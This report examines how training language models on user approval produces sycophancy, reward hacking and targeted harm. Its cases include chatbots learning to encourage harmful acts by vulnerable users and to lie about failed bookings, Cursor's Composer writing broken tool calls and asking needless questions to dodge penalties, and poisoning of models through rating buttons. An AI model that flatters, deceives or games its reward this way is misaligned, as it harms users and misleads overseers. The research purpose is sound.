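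A low sycophancy score also left serious problems undetected. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) added two tests built from cases that OpenAI's existing models handled badly. One covers unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and the other covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The August version of the default model gave acceptable answers in only 50.7% of the dependence cases and 27.3% of the mental health cases. An updated version scored 97.6% and 92.6%. In November, OpenAI confirmed that both tests were now part of its standard pre-launch review.

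The safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May for a new default model, do not include a sycophancy score. Neither do those in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the default models that replaced that model in August. Both reports give results for emotional reliance, and the two August models scored 96.1% and 96.5% on simulated conversations designed to be difficult. These results do not measure sycophancy, because a model can refuse to act as someone's only friend and still praise a bad business plan. The reports therefore do not show whether the 2026 default models flatter people more or less than GPT-5 did.

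OpenAI has improved how it tests models on real conversations. In March 2026, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described a pilot in which OpenAI had the new model rewrite the final answer in past conversations, then labelled the results automatically. By July, OpenAI was using this method to forecast how GPT-5.6 would behave. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicted, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 answers would break the harassment policy. The method avoids the main flaw of the April trial because it does not depend on whether users like the answers, and it could also be used to count flattering ones. But the users in these conversations were replying to an older model, so the method cannot show how a conversation would develop if the new model had been agreeable from the start.

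The promise to block launches is harder to assess, because system cards report test results but say little about how the company weighs them. A case from August 2026 provides partial evidence. In difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of the updated GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were acceptable, compared with 96.7% for the previous default model, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released the model, noting that its live experiments had shown no increase in undesirable answers. Those experiments are better evidence than the 2025 trial because they looked for harmful answers and not just popular ones. But as in 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to a reassuring live trial than to a warning from another test.

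OpenAI has adopted a stricter rule for agents. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had to pass alignment tests before employees could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced this requirement because its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, not because of ChatGPT's flattery in 2025.

Users' preferences still influence ChatGPT, and OpenAI still has commercial reasons to follow them. GPT-5 launched with a router that decides which model answers each question, and OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals that include which responses users prefer. Some users found GPT-5 cold and missed its predecessor. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the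 year. By October, users could also choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly", an option OpenAI had promised in April. In March 2026 OpenAI publicly announced a change to ChatGPT's tone, as it had said it would. It wrote in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that the new version "directly reflects user feedback".

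## Why does training on user approval teach agreement with harmful wishes?

Most people who used the flattering ChatGPT of April 2025 wanted ordinary things from it, such as an opinion on a business plan. But some people want things that will hurt them, and training uses their ratings too. Suppose a man who is trying to stay sober asks a chatbot whether one drink would really matter. He may prefer to hear that it wouldn't. If he clicks thumbs up, the rating records what he liked that evening and stays the same even if he regrets the drink the next morning.

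*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) had already found a milder form of this problem in paid annotators, who were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. They also sometimes chose a persuasive answer that agreed with a user's mistake over a correct one. Unlike the man asking about the drink, the annotators had no personal stake in the answer.

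### From ratings to answers

Post-training does not simply make a model give whichever answer scores highest. In the classic method, training raises the reward and also penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If it did both perfectly, the result would follow a short formula:

π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × exp(r / β)

Here π_ref is the probability of an answer before training, π is its probability afterwards, and r is its total score. β sets the penalty for change, so a smaller β lets the same scores move the model further. The sign ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to 100%. Because of this rescaling, only differences between scores matter, so adding 0.5 to every answer's score would change nothing.

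Now take two answers to the man's question, with numbers invented for illustration. A candid answer scores 1.0 for quality and 0.4 for approval, while an agreeable one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Before training, the model gives each of them half the time. β is 0.1, and the total score is:

r = (1 − a) × quality + a × approval

| Weight on approval (a) | Candid answer's score | Agreeable answer's score | How often the trained model is agreeable |
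|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 21% |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 80% |

At a weight of 0.6 on approval, the agreeable answer scores 0.14 higher than the candid one. Dividing by β gives 1.4, and exp(1.4) is about 4, so the model gives the agreeable answer about four times as often. With a stronger penalty for change (β = 1), the same difference would raise the agreeable answer only from 50% to 53%. In the middle row, the candid answer still scores higher, but the agreeable one already appears in a fifth of replies, about twelve times as often as with no weight on approval.

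Repeating the training can make a behaviour common even if it was almost absent at the start. Suppose earlier safety training has reduced the agreeable answer to 0.1% of replies. One round with a weight of 0.6 raises that to only 0.4%. But if the company keeps collecting new ratings and training again from the latest model, the odds of the agreeable answer grow about fourfold each round, and after five rounds it appears in about half of replies.

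Harm affects training only if part of the score penalises it. Training therefore favours going along with a harmful wish whenever the user's approval adds more to the total score than the penalty subtracts.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model is trained only on user approval. Their main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained for safety. Language models played the users and rated the chatbot's answers.

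In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the current version of the chatbot and labelled the ones that users liked or disliked most. They trained the chatbot on these labels using KTO, a method that can learn from a single thumbs up or down without comparing two answers. They repeated this with each new version until the ratings stopped rising. They did this in four settings, using about 128,000 opening situations written by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

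| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and likes support | Encourage the user, sometimes with advice on how to do it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, cannot see that the booking tool has failed, and dislikes hearing about errors | Claim that the booking had succeeded, cast doubt on the trip, or stall with more questions |
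| Advice on actions | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gives better ratings after enjoying it | Leave out the dangers, so that more users tried it |
| Politics | Reveals a political opinion in a question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before this training, the chatbot behaved well almost all the time, although it gave some bad advice in the third setting and often agreed with users in the fourth. It learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds, and the behaviour became more extreme as training went on.

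Only two of the four settings involve agreement with what the user already wants or believes. The chatbot endorses a user's harmful wish in the therapy setting and a user's opinion in the politics setting. In the flight-booking setting, the user wants a ticket and the chatbot lies to them. The user wondering about cigarettes has no settled wish, and the chatbot helps to create one because smokers in this simulation give better ratings. Agreement is therefore just the easiest way to earn approval. The same training teaches a chatbot to mislead people or change what they want when doing so earns higher ratings.

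### How the chatbot singled out vulnerable users

Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that everyone would reward a chatbot for encouraging a relapse. Many people who talk about their problems would rate a hard truth more highly than support for something they know is bad for them. So the researchers ran the therapy setting again with two kinds of user. The vulnerable users depended on the chatbot, were easy to convince and liked encouragement. The others made up their own minds and rewarded sound advice.

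Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage them to do harmful things while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart by clues in their background information. The result was the same when the researchers removed the description of gullibility and left other differences between the groups.

The ratings of the other 98% of users protect vulnerable users only if the model cannot tell the two groups apart, because the formula applies separately to each context the model can recognise. Suppose the independent users in the earlier example give the candid answer 0.8 for approval and the agreeable one 0.2. With a weight of 0.6 on approval, the trained model is agreeable with them about 0.5% of the time, but still 80% of the time with vulnerable users. If it could not tell the groups apart, it would be agreeable with both about 0.6%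 of the time.

The harm is also hard to see in an average. In this example, the agreeable answer makes up about 2% of all answers, which a company might dismiss as a few stray mistakes. Williams and colleagues found something similar with public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. Training on ratings often barely changed the scores, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ from the original model's.

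They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a certain trigger. Here the trigger was a type of person. Attackers usually plant backdoors on purpose, but this behaviour came from the same process that a company might use to personalise its chatbot.

### Safeguards that helped or backfired

Continuing to teach the model to be safe while it learned from ratings did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. The researchers tried this obvious safeguard by mixing in examples from two public safety datasets, up to 75% of the training data. The model's benchmark scores improved, so a company that relied on those benchmarks would have thought the safeguard was working.

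The other safeguard was a filter. Before each round of training, GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and rejected those in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully, whatever the user thought of them. The researchers tried filters based on a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. These filters often reduced the harm, but none worked best in every case.

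In the booking setting, filtering made the problem harder to see. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, which users would eventually have discovered. Instead, it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such bad weather. The filter missed this because a remark about the weather looks harmless when judged from a single conversation.

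The filter failed differently in therapy talk and politics. It removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became consistently harmful after training on the remaining borderline cases. Slight encouragement passed the filter and earned good ratings, and the chatbot generalised from it to encouragement that the filter would have rejected. Both failures occurred because the filter removed some ways of earning approval but left approval as the goal.

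A model used as a judge after training detected blatant harm better than subtle steering. This method also requires conversations like those in the training data, which outside testers usually do not have.

### Would real users have the same effect?

The obvious objection is that no real person rated these answers. The simulated users followed instructions, so the vulnerable ones rewarded encouragement far more reliably than real people would. The conversations also involved far more temptation than real ones, most of which concern things like recipes and spreadsheets. In most settings the same small model played both the chatbot and the rater, which may have made high ratings easier to get. Williams and colleagues themselves call the advice setting unrealistic, because a user who tries something harmful reliably has a good experience.

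Their main reply is that the result needs only a few vulnerable users. They saw little sign of the effect fading as they made this group smaller. This is a good answer to the claim that most users are sensible, but a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a pattern, and the experiment does not establish how many it would need among millions of mostly unrelated chats.

There is also some evidence from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human judgments taught models to mislead their judges on factual and coding questions. Those judges were outside annotators, who should be harder to exploit than users. A model generally has no information about the annotator who will score its answer, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general. When users rate their own conversations, the model can tailor its answers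 to the hopes and worries they have described.

Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion weights, more than three times as many as the Llama model. A different training method gave similar results in early trials. However, training on conversations of up to ten steps did not increase harm further, because the training became unstable. The study therefore provides no evidence that a chatbot would learn to influence someone gradually over a long conversation.

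Repeating the experiment with real people would mean letting a chatbot urge them to take drugs and recording whether they approved. The simulation shows that training on approval alone is enough to produce the behaviour, even in a model with safety training. A company cannot use it to predict how often the behaviour would occur in a product where approval is one score among several, as it was in the April 2025 update.

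### Why ordinary preference training changed opinions so little

Approval does not always seem to have this strong an effect. Bhatia and colleagues measured the stances of four small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families throughout post-training. They mostly did not find that training on human preferences pulled the models toward the opinions of the people who judged them.

Fine-tuning on example answers set most of the stances, and did so early. When a Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, nearing its peak within the first 9% of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, that probability rose by only 0.01, while its support for immigration rose by 0.15. The people who built these datasets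 wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions.

The surprising WildChat result probably comes from the chatbot's side of the conversations. Users' messages were full of opinions, but the chatbot was GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, and 72% of the examples on the tested topics were neutral. Fine-tuning normally teaches a model to write the assistant's replies, with the user's messages as context. If a user argues for closing the border and GPT-3.5 gives points for both sides, the new model learns to give points for both sides too. A company that retrains on its users' chats may therefore pass on its previous model's habits more than its users' opinions.

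Bhatia and colleagues next trained the models on two popular datasets of human and machine preferences, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using three methods. They describe the resulting drift as minimal, which is fair for most but not all of their results. On UltraFeedback, support for immigration rose by 0.02 to 0.18, depending on the method, and one method raised support for action on climate change by 0.27.

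The researchers suspected the data were responsible. In both datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances and differed in length, tone or style. To test this, they built a new set of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it, and always labelled the same side as preferred.

With this wider gap in values, DPO, a method that learns directly from pairs of answers, raised one model's support for immigration by 0.53. When the researchers marked the opposing answers as preferred, the model moved only part of the way, because its earlier fine-tuning had made such answers unlikely. PPO, the classic method with a separate reward model, barely moved it in either direction. Loosening PPO's penalty for change allowed more drift, as the formula predicts. But Bhatia and colleagues report that a larger β led to more drift under DPO, the reverse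 of what the formula implies. The formula is a better guide to the direction in which scores push a model than to how far a given method will move it.

### How both results can be true

The formula explains much of the apparent conflict, since only differences in score can change a model. If two answers about immigration take the same side and one is better written, training rewards the better writing and doesn't change the model's stance. In the therapy experiment, the liked and disliked answers differed mainly in whether they supported the harmful wish, so training changed how the model responded to such wishes. Ratings from a real product would presumably contain both kinds of case, because users may like one answer for its clear recipe and another for giving them permission to have a drink.

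Repeating the training also matters. Bhatia and colleagues trained on fixed datasets of answers, while Williams and colleagues gathered new answers from each version of the chatbot, so each slightly more agreeable version supplied the examples for the next. This resembles the calculation in which a reply's probability rises from one in a thousand to one in two after five rounds.

The two studies also measured different things. Bhatia and colleagues asked neutral questions, which measure only a model's default stance. Williams and colleagues made the user's wish or opinion apparent and measured whether the chatbot went along with it. A model that has learned to agree with people on every side could keep the same default stance and still go along with users very often.

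### When one group supplies more of the answers

Users' opinions could still shift a model's default stance if a company chose training examples by user ratings, because answers that please the largest group of raters would then be more common in the data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such an imbalance in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, using examples from opinion surveys rather than from chatbot users.

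They took American survey questions on which two groups gave different majority answers, such as Democrats and Republicans, and trained three models of seven or eight billion weights on eleven mixtures. At one end, every example gave the first group's answer, and at the other, every example gave the second group's. They then measured which group the model sided with:

agreement with group 1 = answers matching group 1 ÷ (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

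A model that gives the Democrats' answer to 120 questions and the Republicans' to 40 has an agreement score of 120 ÷ 160, or 0.75. If only 60% of its training examples gave the Democrats' answers, it has amplified their majority by 0.15. (These numbers are again only an illustration.)

All five training sequences that Liu and colleagues tried amplified the majority view on reworded training questions. The effect was strongest with fine-tuning alone and sequences ending in DPO, and weakest with sequences ending in GRPO, which compares several of the model's own answers to each question. On questions that training had not covered, the models still moved toward the majority view, but less. When the models learned to reason before answering, their agreement scores stayed close to the actual proportions.

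These results fit with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning strongly shapes a model's stances. They also show that a modest majority in the training data can become a larger one in the model. The researchers kept only questions on which the groups disagreed, which made the gap in values as wide as possible. Mixing in general tasks did not prevent amplification, but ordinary chat data rarely present opinions as correct answers, as this training data did.

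Undoing a partisan lean also depended on the training method. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture returned the tested model to the middle, however strong its earlier preference. DPO on a balanced mixture left the model close to its earlier position, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing answers to return to the middle. Some training sequences that included GRPO could not restore balance with any mixture.

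A model's leaning can also spread to other models through answers that have nothing to do with opinions. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets, including one of school mathematics problems, then trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination of method and test set, the smaller model leaned toward its teacher's side on the survey questions. A company that trains its model on another model's answers could therefore inherit the preferences of that model's raters without collecting any opinions itself.

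### Users' values or the grader's wishes?

A user's rating is an imperfect record of his values. The man who asked about the drink values his sobriety, since he is trying to keep it, but he rewarded the model for giving him permission to drink. A model trained on his rating learns something about what he rewards. It could pick up a habit of giving permission, or become a reward-seeker that works out what its rater wants and supplies it.

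*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through actions its designers did not intend. A well-known program that learned to spin a boat in circles to collect points was hacking its reward, though it had no concept of reward. A coding model that decides not to cheat because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward, even though it behaves as intended.

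By this standard, the chatbots that lied about bookings were hacking their reward, but the experiment does not show that they were seeking it. Williams and colleagues looked for clues by letting a therapy-trained model reason privately before it answered. Its reasoning hardly ever led it to decide against encouraging harm. It almost always justified the encouragement as good for the user, even in situations the researchers had written to make this very hard, and it sometimes misread the facts to do so. It was often willing to manipulate people, supposedly for their own benefit.

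This looks more like the model rationalising a habit than working out how the user will rate its answer. But the evidence is weak, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its answer. Talk of the user's wellbeing could also reassure anyone who reads such reasoning to check a model for bad intentions.

The method that Højmark and colleagues used in their test with broken promises does not rely on written reasoning. They also applied it to trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, with the grader and users preferring opposite styles. The measure is how far the model's behaviour changes when the two preferences are reversed:

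gap = how often the model uses a style when the grader wants it and users don't − how often it uses that style when users want it and the grader doesn't

The reversal is needed because a model might assume that users want whatever the grader rewards. If it still follows the grader after learning that users want the opposite, it cannot be trying to please them.

Across 14 coding evaluations, o3 sided with the grader more as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between users and the company's leaders, with no grader involved, the side it favored changed comparatively little. Training had thus made it more responsive to the grader in particular rather than to people's preferences in general. In a separate test, an open OpenAI model trained to cheat on its tests was far more sensitive to the grader than the original model, with an average gap of 86 percentage points compared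 with 33.

These coding results may not carry over to ordinary chat. Højmark and colleagues note that a model could rely on rules of thumb about pleasing users in chat, even if it thinks explicitly about graders when it works as an agent. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3, using versions from before and after training on automatically checked tasks, and did not find it. One course project on one model cannot overturn the o3 results, but it counts against Meinke's broader view that models now quite generally become reward-seekers.

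Researchers are beginning to study why only some training produces reward-seekers. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, reward-seeking became dominant when training was varied enough, even if it was very rare at the start. Højmark and colleagues point out that following the grader's preferences is a strategy that scores well on many kinds of task.

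The same reasoning can be applied to user ratings. A chatbot trained only on conversations about alcohol can score well by habitually saying that one drink is fine. If its training also covers politics, travel and money, that habit helps in only a small share of conversations, so the chatbot gains more from working out what each user wants to hear. User ratings cover almost every subject people talk about, so training on them could favour this more general strategy. This remains a conjecture for chatbots, because neither Williams and colleagues nor Højmark and colleagues ran the test of beliefs on a model trained on user ratings.

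How a company should respond depends on whether the chatbot encourages people to drink out of habit or because it seeks reward. The company can weaken a habit by training on conversations in which the chatbot declines to encourage drinking. Højmark and colleagues warn that the same training may teach a reward-seeker only that graders now disapprove of such encouragement in certain situations. It would then stop wherever it expected the company to be checking, and might carry on wherever it thought only the user's opinion counted.

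## What happens when a model is retrained continually on live use?

In Williams and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot became more harmful with each round of training on simulated users' ratings. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has run a similar process with real customers. In March 2026 it reported that it could retrain and release its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours.

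Cursor's customers are close to a best case for this kind of training, because programmers usually want code that works and can often find out within minutes whether it does.

### From autocomplete to a five-hour loop

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained the idea with a simplified reward. (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward.) The model gets 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and 0 for suggesting nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for making a suggestion is:

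0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, while one with a 10% chance has an average reward of -0.15. The model therefore gets the most reward by making no suggestion when the chance is below 25%. Cursor's actual formula is more complicated, but it had the intended effect. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

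This kind of training needs fresh data because each update is based on the results of the current model's actions. Once the weights change, those results come from an older model. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can train the next one, which took 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab.

Composer does larger jobs, such as reading files, running commands and editing code on request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe its loop:

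1. Programmers use the current version, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words and parts of words) from these interactions and turns them into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust all the weights and updates them.
4. It tests the new version, partly on its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing has become much worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

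Companies usually train coding models on simulated tasks rather than live use. A simulation can imitate a computer well, but imitating the person giving the instructions is much harder. Training on live use avoids that problem.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in a live A/B test. The newer version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues do not give the underlying rates. If users had complained about 10% of answers before, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring that to about 9.7%. The gains are modest, but kept edits are better evidence of quality than a thumbs up, because users who keep an edit are relying on it.

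### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer also learned to hack its reward. To read a file or run a command, it has to write a tool call, an instruction in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by deliberately writing invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

The model could learn to make broken calls even though Cursor never rewarded them. The probabilities of a model's possible next steps must add up to 100%, so penalising failed attempts at a hard task makes the other steps more likely, including broken calls, which were never penalised. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

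The second hack was harder to recognise because it looked like reasonable caution. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Asking is sometimes the right response, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without intervention, Composer would have made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

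In both cases, Composer could avoid a penalty by not making a proper attempt. Tab's simplified reward is designed to let it avoid a penalty by staying silent, because a programmer loses little when autocomplete makes no suggestion. But a programmer who asks Composer for a repair and gets an unnecessary question still has broken code.

Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the first trick and used the second, "recognizing" that it would go unpunished. If that were literally true, Composer would be seeking reward under Højmark and colleagues' definition. But Cursor reports no test of what the model believed about its rewards, and a habit could produce the same behaviour.

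### Do real users expose a cheating model?

Cursor acknowledges that live training creates more opportunities for reward hacking, since any step from collecting data to calculating rewards may contain a loophole. But it argues that cheating is harder to get away with in live use. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and object when the model doesn't help, so each attempted hack helps expose a flaw in the training.

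This argument is convincing for code that fails to run. The programmer sees an error, then undoes the edit or writes an annoyed message, and Cursor can use these signals to lower the reward. But Composer's two hacks persisted despite real users, because the reward did not register what those users presumably disliked. Cursor's staff had to find and fix the loopholes. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That is true by definition, but reward hacking occurs when the reward does not capture what users want.

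The argument is much weaker when a bad answer pleases the user. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of training on Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, whose users can mark an answer with a heart. Meta chose hearts as the training signal partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week later.

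The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart. They added its score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, then compared three versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
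| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28% increase means users gave about 128 per 100,000 answers instead of 100. The helpfulness score came from a model trained on expert annotators' judgments. Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both new versions. According to the paper's introduction, training maintained helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with the aggressive version's results.

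The goodbyes were a reward hack. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, especially when a user's message was unclear. Han and colleagues found this by reading conversations rather than from users' ratings, since hearts went up.

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users do not get an error message when an answer is bad. The reward model also tended to score refusals low, even when refusing was right, because people rarely give them hearts. Removing unsafe examples from its training data helped only slightly, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

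Better predictions would not have solved the problem, because what users loved was a poor guide to what would help them. Meta could already forecast very accurately what users would love. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that users gave.

Fast retraining makes it more harmful to discover a fault late. OpenAI needed about three days to conclude that its April 2025 update was faulty. A company releasing a new version every five hours could put out 14 more in that time, each trained on people's reactions to the one before.

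### Learning from what users write

A heart or a discarded edit shows little about what was right or wrong with an answer. Users often explain this in their next message, and three research teams have developed ways to train models on these messages.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, analysed real conversations with ChatGPT from the WildChat dataset. About 27% of users' messages refined a request or gave feedback on an answer, while only 1% expressed praise or satisfaction. The study describes two ways to train a model on such conversations. In the first, the model rewrites an unsatisfactory answer using the user's next message and is then trained to prefer the rewrite. The second also works when the user never replies. It summarises a user's past conversations as a persona, such as a person who likes statistics, and generates 64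 answers to a request. A reward model uses the persona to pick the best and worst answers, and the model is trained to prefer the best.

Ten people compared the retrained versions with the original Llama model and preferred them in 73% and 74% of cases. The first method depended heavily on filtering out bad data, including harmful feedback. Its win rate in an automated test rose by 23.4 percentage points with filtering and by 2.5 without it. But the filter scored rewrites on general quality and how well they suited the user, so it could let through an answer that suited the user but harmed them.

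A method from Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, needs neither a rewrite nor a reward model. It is called self-distillation because the model acts as its own teacher. The model calculates how likely each word of its answer was, first from the conversation up to that point and then with the user's next message added:

signal for a word = log(probability with the user's next message ÷ probability without it)

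A user might ask for a yes or no, get a full sentence, and complain about the extra words. With the complaint in its context, the model gives those words a lower probability than before. If the probability of one word falls from 0.6 to 0.15, the training signal for that word is log(0.15/0.6), or about −1.4, and training makes the word less likely in future. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing.

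Training on 14,000 real conversations brought small gains. Qwen3-8B's win rate on a standard chat test, for example, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Adapting to one user was much faster. After only 50 interactions, a simulated user who liked short, casual answers preferred the trained version of a smaller model more than 85% of the time. In another test, the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, and the model soon reversed its style too.

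Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer a model toward unsafe behaviour. If the man trying to stay sober answers a warning about drinking with "stop lecturing me", the model may give the warning a lower probability once that message is in its context. Training would then make it less likely to warn him next time. Existing safety training offers some protection, because if the model would still warn him after the complaint, training would change little. The researchers suggest giving the model principles for interpreting feedback, but they did not test this.

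Developers can also write the corrections themselves. Cursor used a related technique for Composer 2.5 in May 2026, inserting hints, such as a list of available tools, where the model had made a mistake.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies continual retraining to OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. As they use it, their conversations go to a server that retrains the underlying model. A judge model scores each answer by what happened next and turns any correction into a hint for training.

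The researchers tested this with three simulated users who shared one model. A student wanted homework that did not look as if AI had written it, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted warm comments for students. After about 10 sessions on average, the model met each user's preference in its first reply, before the user mentioned it. Reaching the same point took 15 sessions when a separate model was trained for each user, and about 15 with two systems that stored notes instead of changing the weights.

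The student's case is a small example of harmful compliance. He was trying to hide his use of AI, and Wang and colleagues counted it as a success when the model helped him do so without being asked. Because the three users shared one set of weights, training the model for him also changed it for the teacher. Wang and colleagues did not test how the model would respond to a fourth person with none of these preferences.

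None of the three teams tested safety in their main experiments. They measured whether the models suited users, followed instructions or solved problems, so it is unclear whether the same training also made the models more willing to help with dangerous requests. This is worth checking because safety scores fell at Meta.

### How few users can change a model for everyone?

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested a common assumption among companies that one malicious user's ratings will make no difference among millions. Their simulated attacker could write prompts and rate the answers, but could not write the answers or access the training data directly. The researchers steered a model into producing a false claim some of the time, rated that answer up, and mixed these ratings with ordinary feedback. They then trained the model on the mixture and questioned it without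 steering.

The main experiments used a small model with seven billion weights and 2,000 ratings, 10% of them malicious. In multiple-choice tests, the model's rate of choosing false statements about an invented animal rose from 5% to as much as 65%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%.

The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share of all ratings. When 100 of them, few enough for one person to give, were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the malicious ratings all move the model in the same direction, while most ordinary feedback is about other topics, so even a large amount of it does not counteract them.

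Planting a false fact was much harder when the model answered in its own words. In most of these tests, it reverted to its original answer. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, the false claim appeared in only 16% of answers. The attack also worked with DPO, but its effect in the multiple-choice test was only about 11%. Training through a separate reward model may offer more protection. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) found that this made it hard for small-scale poisoning by annotators to carry over to the final model.

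Insecure code was a worrying exception. After the attack, 60% of the model's free-form solutions contained a particular security flaw. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new fact. The flawed code still did its job, so a programmer might well keep it. A measure based on kept edits would then count the flaw as a success, which is a problem for Cursor's argument even in programming.

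These experiments do not show that anyone has poisoned a commercial model through its rating buttons. Companies may filter their feedback in ways that outsiders cannot test. Hillel and colleagues told major providers about the weakness and called for defences but did not test any.

Their results do suggest which defences are worth trying:

- **Limiting each account's influence on a subject.** This follows from the finding that the number of malicious ratings matters, although an attacker could open more accounts.
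- **Ignoring ratings of dictated answers.** When a user supplies the words, as people did with some of Tay's tweets, approval of the answer says little about the model.
- **Judging a user's whole record.** Ju and colleagues' filters worked this way, though subtle abuse got past them.
- **Testing for specific harms before release.** The poisoned models' scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a company would need to check for things like insecure code directly.

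A five-hour cycle leaves little time for any check that requires people to read conversations. A company can release less often or examine new feedback before training on it, but the data will then come from an older version of the model, which makes the training less reliable.

### Holding on to approved behaviour

Another approach is to limit how far feedback can move a model, whoever gives it. Researchers use the term continual alignment for updating a model's behaviour repeatedly as preferences change while keeping what earlier training got right. Chen and colleagues express the goal as a quantity for training to minimise, which in simplified form is:

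loss = mismatch with current preferences + λ × departure from earlier approved behaviour

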